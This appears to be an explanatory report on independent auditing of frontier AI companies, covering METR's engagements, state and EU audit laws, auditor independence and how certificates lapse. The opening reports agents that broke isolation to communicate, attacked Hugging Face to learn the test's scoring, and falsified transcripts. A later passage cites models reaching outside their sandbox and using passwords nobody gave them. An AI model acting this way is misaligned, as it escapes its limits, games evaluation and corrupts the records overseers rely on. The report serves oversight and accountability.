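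METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Those that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Reading every transcript, at one hour each, would have taken three people 54 eight-hour days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. For instance, their classifier was so poor at telling two kinds of message apart that they combined them into one category.

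In a random sample of 30 agent runs, 9 (30 percent) had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 15 to 49 percent, so the sample shows that this agent's influence was widespread but measures its extent only roughly.

Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, or about 90 transcripts if the figure applies to the whole set. All the falsifications the investigators recognised were small, but they may have missed others, so the true share could be higher. An auditor investigating this kind of incident needs a second record that the agents can't alter, such as the tamper-evident logs required at AAL-4.

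OpenAI paid nothing for the investigation but provided about $400,000 in free credits for using its models. That is within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. Few outside investigators could afford this themselves, so a company could limit an investigation by providing fewer credits.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to METR, OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report noted them. OpenAI also published its own account, but the investigators did not see it beforehand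 or check its claims.

### Objections to the terms

A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to work with that evaluator again. A reader commenting on METR's online summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR acknowledges some of this pressure. In the four-company report, it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly to maintain good relationships. In the OpenAI investigation, the investigators worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

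METR has criticised companies despite the pressure. It said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports was inadequately supported and that another understated the acceleration of the company's research. But readers see only the criticism METR published, so they can't judge how much it softened or left out.

Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial condition. The operational condition is harder to meet when the company provides the models, the data and the workspace.

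Other critics object to how little the public can check. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict on Anthropic without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get a report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without publishing it, which would address Anthropic's concern that the information could help other AI developers.

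According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about working together on evaluations.) Nobody can repeat the November assessment from its public version, but a second evaluator with access to the redacted evidence could at least say whether they reached the same conclusions.

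### How the engagements compare

The assurance levels in this table are rough judgements based on each engagement's access, length and methods.

| | Four-company report | May review of Anthropic's report | November assessment of Anthropic | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | Did the section on automated research support its conclusion? | Is Anthropic improving its models faster, and how much is due to AI? | What did the agents do, and why? |
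| People | METR staff | METR staff | Equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Three investigators |
| Time | One-month assessment window | Review of one section, in two versions | Eleven weeks | Six days on site |
| Access | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | The report and some non-public material | Internal data and about 15 interviews | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and answers from staff |
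| Payment | None | None | None, but free tokens | None, but about $400,000 in free credits |
| Publication terms | Companies could redact information or leave silently, but could not veto the report | METR tried to indicate where it relied on non-public evidence | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Finding | Small rogue deployments were plausible, but highly robust ones were not | The evidence was inadequate, though METR agreed with the conclusion | About twice as fast, mostly because of AI | About 1,200 agents communicated and 700 joined the attack |
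| Closest level | AAL-1, with some access typical of AAL-2 | AAL-1 | AAL-2, but only on one subject | AAL-2 for its records, AAL-1 for its length |

The November assessment came closest to a full AAL-2 audit because METR spent months at the company, interviewed staff and analysed internal data. A full audit would also have had to cover areas such as security and release decisions. The OpenAI investigators had detailed records of one incident but did not examine how the company normally operates.

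None of the four engagements came close to AAL-3, at which auditors have the authority to examine any process or decision. OpenAI chose which dates its investigators could examine, and Anthropic was able to cancel the check on its computing power after the assessment began.

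## Who certifies, under what rules, and when a certificate lapses

Anthropic could cancel part of METR's assessment because no law required it. Illinois will remove some of that freedom in 2028, when it becomes the first US state to make the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year. Other governments and standards bodies have made different choices about who sets the standard, who approves the auditor, who pays and who reads the report. No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires anyone to certify a general-purpose frontier model before its release.

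### Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

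The law requires an auditor to check each company's procedures. The company has to publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls, such as whether the responsible managers have enough authority. The auditor will probably look at the company's own test results, but the report doesn't have to include any tests of the model by the auditor.

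A company audited against its own framework writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a framework promises extra safeguards only once a model can design a new pathogen without help, a company whose model falls slightly short of that can pass the audit without the safeguards.

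Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of all the company's duties under the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of the framework requirements, which might leave out other duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

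The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has to publish, though the company may ban copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, so the company decides what its regulators initially see. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full report in some cases.

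A company that skips the audit can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million for each repeat. The maximum first penalty is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost, and it equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. Bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

Compliance with a federal regime could eventually replace compliance with the Illinois law, but Morrison Foerster points out that the federal regime would also have to require independent audits.

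### California

California has started by regulating auditors and has not made audits compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. This recognition is a form of accreditation. The law's audits check the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors applying for recognition must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, but the law doesn't require them to test any particular model.

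The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors or ending their recognition. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. The law doesn't specify what happens to audits a disqualified auditor has already signed.

An early version of SB 813 would have created certificates for the AI models themselves. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have licensed private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and the certifiers could have decertified a model that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. Under the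 final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters. MLex (2026) reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The first Illinois audits will start a year before California's registration requirement takes effect, and on the same day that its criteria for recognised auditors are due.

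Virginia may follow. Its legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California ones.)

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies write their own minimum standards for internal controls and have until January 31, 2027, to put them in place, as Stan reported, so an auditor hired on time may have no agreed standard to apply for the first month.

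Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by January 31, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Since the auditor has no deadline for finishing, the committee may meet before the auditor has any findings.

The December commitments mention monitoring the models but don't specify a test or pass mark. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assurance firm objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

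### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models.

The developer of a high-risk system must test it, document it and show that it meets the law's requirements. For most uses on the law's list, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer does this assessment itself. Systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits need an outside assessor unless the developer has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval process, which often involves an outside assessor.

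These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Self-assessment is cheaper and doesn't depend on a supply of qualified assessors, but the developer judges its own work. An outside assessor under the AI Act mainly reviews the developer's quality management and technical documents. If the developer's tests are inadequate, the assessor has to run its own. It can also access the trained model, including its weights, but only after other reasonable methods have failed.

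General-purpose models don't receive a certificate. The developers of the most capable ones must test them for systemic risks, including by red-teaming. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the rules don't require outside testing of every model. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through its interface or to its source code.

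Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to independent evaluations, at least when they can find qualified evaluators, as Brundage and colleagues explained in January 2026. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it by then.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AEF-1

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to manage its AI work. An auditor checks whether this system exists and whether staff follow it.

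The certificate covers a company's management system, not the behaviour of its models. Suppose a company measures how often its chatbot reveals private data, finds a rate of 2 percent, and has the right manager sign a document accepting the risk. The company may have followed its management system perfectly, but a customer would be wrong to take the certificate as evidence that the chatbot doesn't reveal private data.

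AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and four other organisations founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues report that it calls for evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, how the company limited their access, what they were not allowed to publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their pay can't depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their own methods. The standard covers the terms of the evaluation and not its outcome, so an evaluation can meet AEF-1 even if the model fails every test.

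| Rule | Does an outsider have to test the system? | Who approves the assessor? | Who sees the results? | When is a new assessment due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nobody, but the law sets conditions | The company sees everything; the state and the public get a redacted report | Every year |
| California SB 813 | No, and audits are voluntary | A state agency | The state gets a yearly summary of the auditor's methods | Not specified |
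| White House Accord | Not specified | Nobody | A committee of the company's board reviews compliance | Not specified |
| EU high-risk systems, self-assessed | No, the developer tests its own system | Not applicable | Authorities can demand the documents | After a substantial modification |
| EU high-risk systems, assessed from outside | Only if the developer's tests are inadequate | National authorities | The developer and the assessor; authorities can demand the documents | After four or five years, or a substantial modification |
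| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Accreditation bodies | The company; customers usually see only the certificate | Yearly checks, with renewal after three years |

### What happened in New York City

New York City has enforced an audit law for automated hiring tools since July 2023, with discouraging results. Employers may not use certain tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Unlike the Illinois law, it requires the auditor to measure what the tool does. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the auditor reports an "impact ratio" for women of 30/40 = 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while using a tool with a very low one.

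In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audits for 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or doesn't use such a tool.

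The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

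Illinois avoids part of this problem because its criteria, computing power and revenue, are more objective than how much a tool assists a decision. Morrison Foerster notes that the state will also publish a list of the developers that file the required disclosure statements, so anyone can check whether a listed company has published its audit. But a developer that wrongly claims to have used less than 10^26 operations would not be on the list, and the state would need computing records to find it.

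### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

A published audit is of little use if the auditor was afraid to report bad news. The Illinois law bans payment that depends on the audit's result, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. California's criteria include a similar ban. But in both states the company can choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues warn that such competition for contracts can lead to rubber-stamping.

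Few people are qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in outside safety assessments of frontier AI had a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had roughly 21 to 50, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

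The same experts also move between companies, research groups and government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement its AI safety law, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to a California state agency. These moves are not improper, but they show how hard it would be to find experienced auditors who have no ties to the companies and don't expect to have any in future.

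Many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let other team members own them if they disclosed it. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Auditors may also own a small stake through an index fund, so the rules need to set a limit on indirect holdings.

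Many commentators on the rules stand to gain from them. Desai's article recommends accredited AI assurance and discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells it. EY, one of the world's largest audit firms, has published advice for company boards on the accord (*What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, by Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* describes insurers as a natural source of funding for audits, and two of its many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. Desai's complaint that the accord leaves "independent" undefined, for example, is correct and easy to check. But readers should be more sceptical when a firm argues that only firms like itself are qualified.

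### Proposed remedies and their costs

One remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client. Other fields typically consider independence in doubt at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. The frontier AI industry may be too small for this. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the accord, at least one of them would provide a sixth or more of its income, or about 17 percent. The auditor would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 percent and more than ten to stay below 10. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work.

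Cooling-off periods, during which people who leave an AI company can't audit it, would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of auditors. As a compromise, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job for the audit team without leading it.

The most thorough change would be to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. Good evidence for this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The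 experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating an assessment of an AI company.

A levy on AI companies could provide the central fund. A levy of 0.1 percent on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough for about ten AAL-2 audits at the estimated price. The levy would probably require a law, and someone would have to assign the auditors and judge their work.

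Insurers could pay instead. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate audits. However, an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $10 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between them. Customers could also share the cost, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

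Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The laws in Illinois and California still let the audited company pay. Brundage and colleagues propose that, whoever pays, an independent body should inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials if necessary, like the board the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Such a body would have to recruit its own AI experts from the same few hundred people.

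### When a certificate should lapse

The simplest rule is a fixed term. It is easy to administer and works well for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a launch. It works badly for a model that the company keeps updating. Suppose material changes, meaning changes big enough to affect what the certificate claims, occur at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that none has occurred after t years is

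e^(−λt)

and the average share of a one-year term that passes before the first one is

(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

If a system undergoes two material changes a year, its certificate has only a 14 percent chance of still describing it at expiry, and on average describes it for 43 percent of the term. With 12 changes a year, the average falls to about a month.

A certificate could instead end when a material change occurs. Each certificate would have to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus on this for AI.

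A coding agent might be certified as using a password nobody gave it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If an engineer then divides the weights file differently among the chips, the certificate should remain valid, because this changes the file's hash but not the weights or the agent's replies.

A week later, a colleague shortens the system prompt to save money, deleting a paragraph that describes the sandbox and its rules. The hash of the weights doesn't change this time, but the update should void the certificate. In Anthropic's Siren test, changes such as describing the sandbox in the instructions made models reach outside it up to 96 percent less often. If the deleted paragraph had been cutting password use by 96 percent, the rate would rise 25-fold, for example from 1 in 2,000 tasks to 1 in 80.

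Small changes can also add up. If each of 12 monthly updates raises the failure rate by 10 percent, no single update looks important, but together they multiply the rate by 1.1^12, or about 3.1. An agent that started with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would end the year at about 1 in 640, well over its limit. The auditor should therefore compare each update with the version that was certified, not with the previous update.

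Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning after release doesn't need one for changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment. A company could similarly reduce repeat assessments by asking its auditor to approve a range of system prompts in advance, after testing the riskiest ones.

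Continuous monitoring is the third option. Automated tests run all the time, and the certificate's status changes if the results do. Desai describes a commercial scheme that partly does this by repeating its technical tests every quarter. It combines an established security audit with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. More frequent tests find problems sooner but raise more false alarms. A daily test with a 1 percent false alarm rate has a 97 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Automatically voiding a certificate each time would be unreasonable, so Brundage and colleagues suggest flagging or downgrading it until someone has reviewed the change.

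Monitoring also misses whatever the tests don't measure. It might detect within hours that an agent has started using stray passwords, but not that the company has disbanded the team that investigates such reports. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine all three approaches, with a thorough review of the organisation once or twice a year, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and constant automated checks of behaviour.

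Customers also need to know when a certificate has lapsed. If the only public record is a document on the company's website, customers may keep relying on it after the auditor has withdrawn the certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker, run by the body that oversees auditors, that would show each company's auditor and latest audit conclusions. A customer could then look up a certificate's current status, much as a Nevada casino can check whether a slot machine is still on the approved list.
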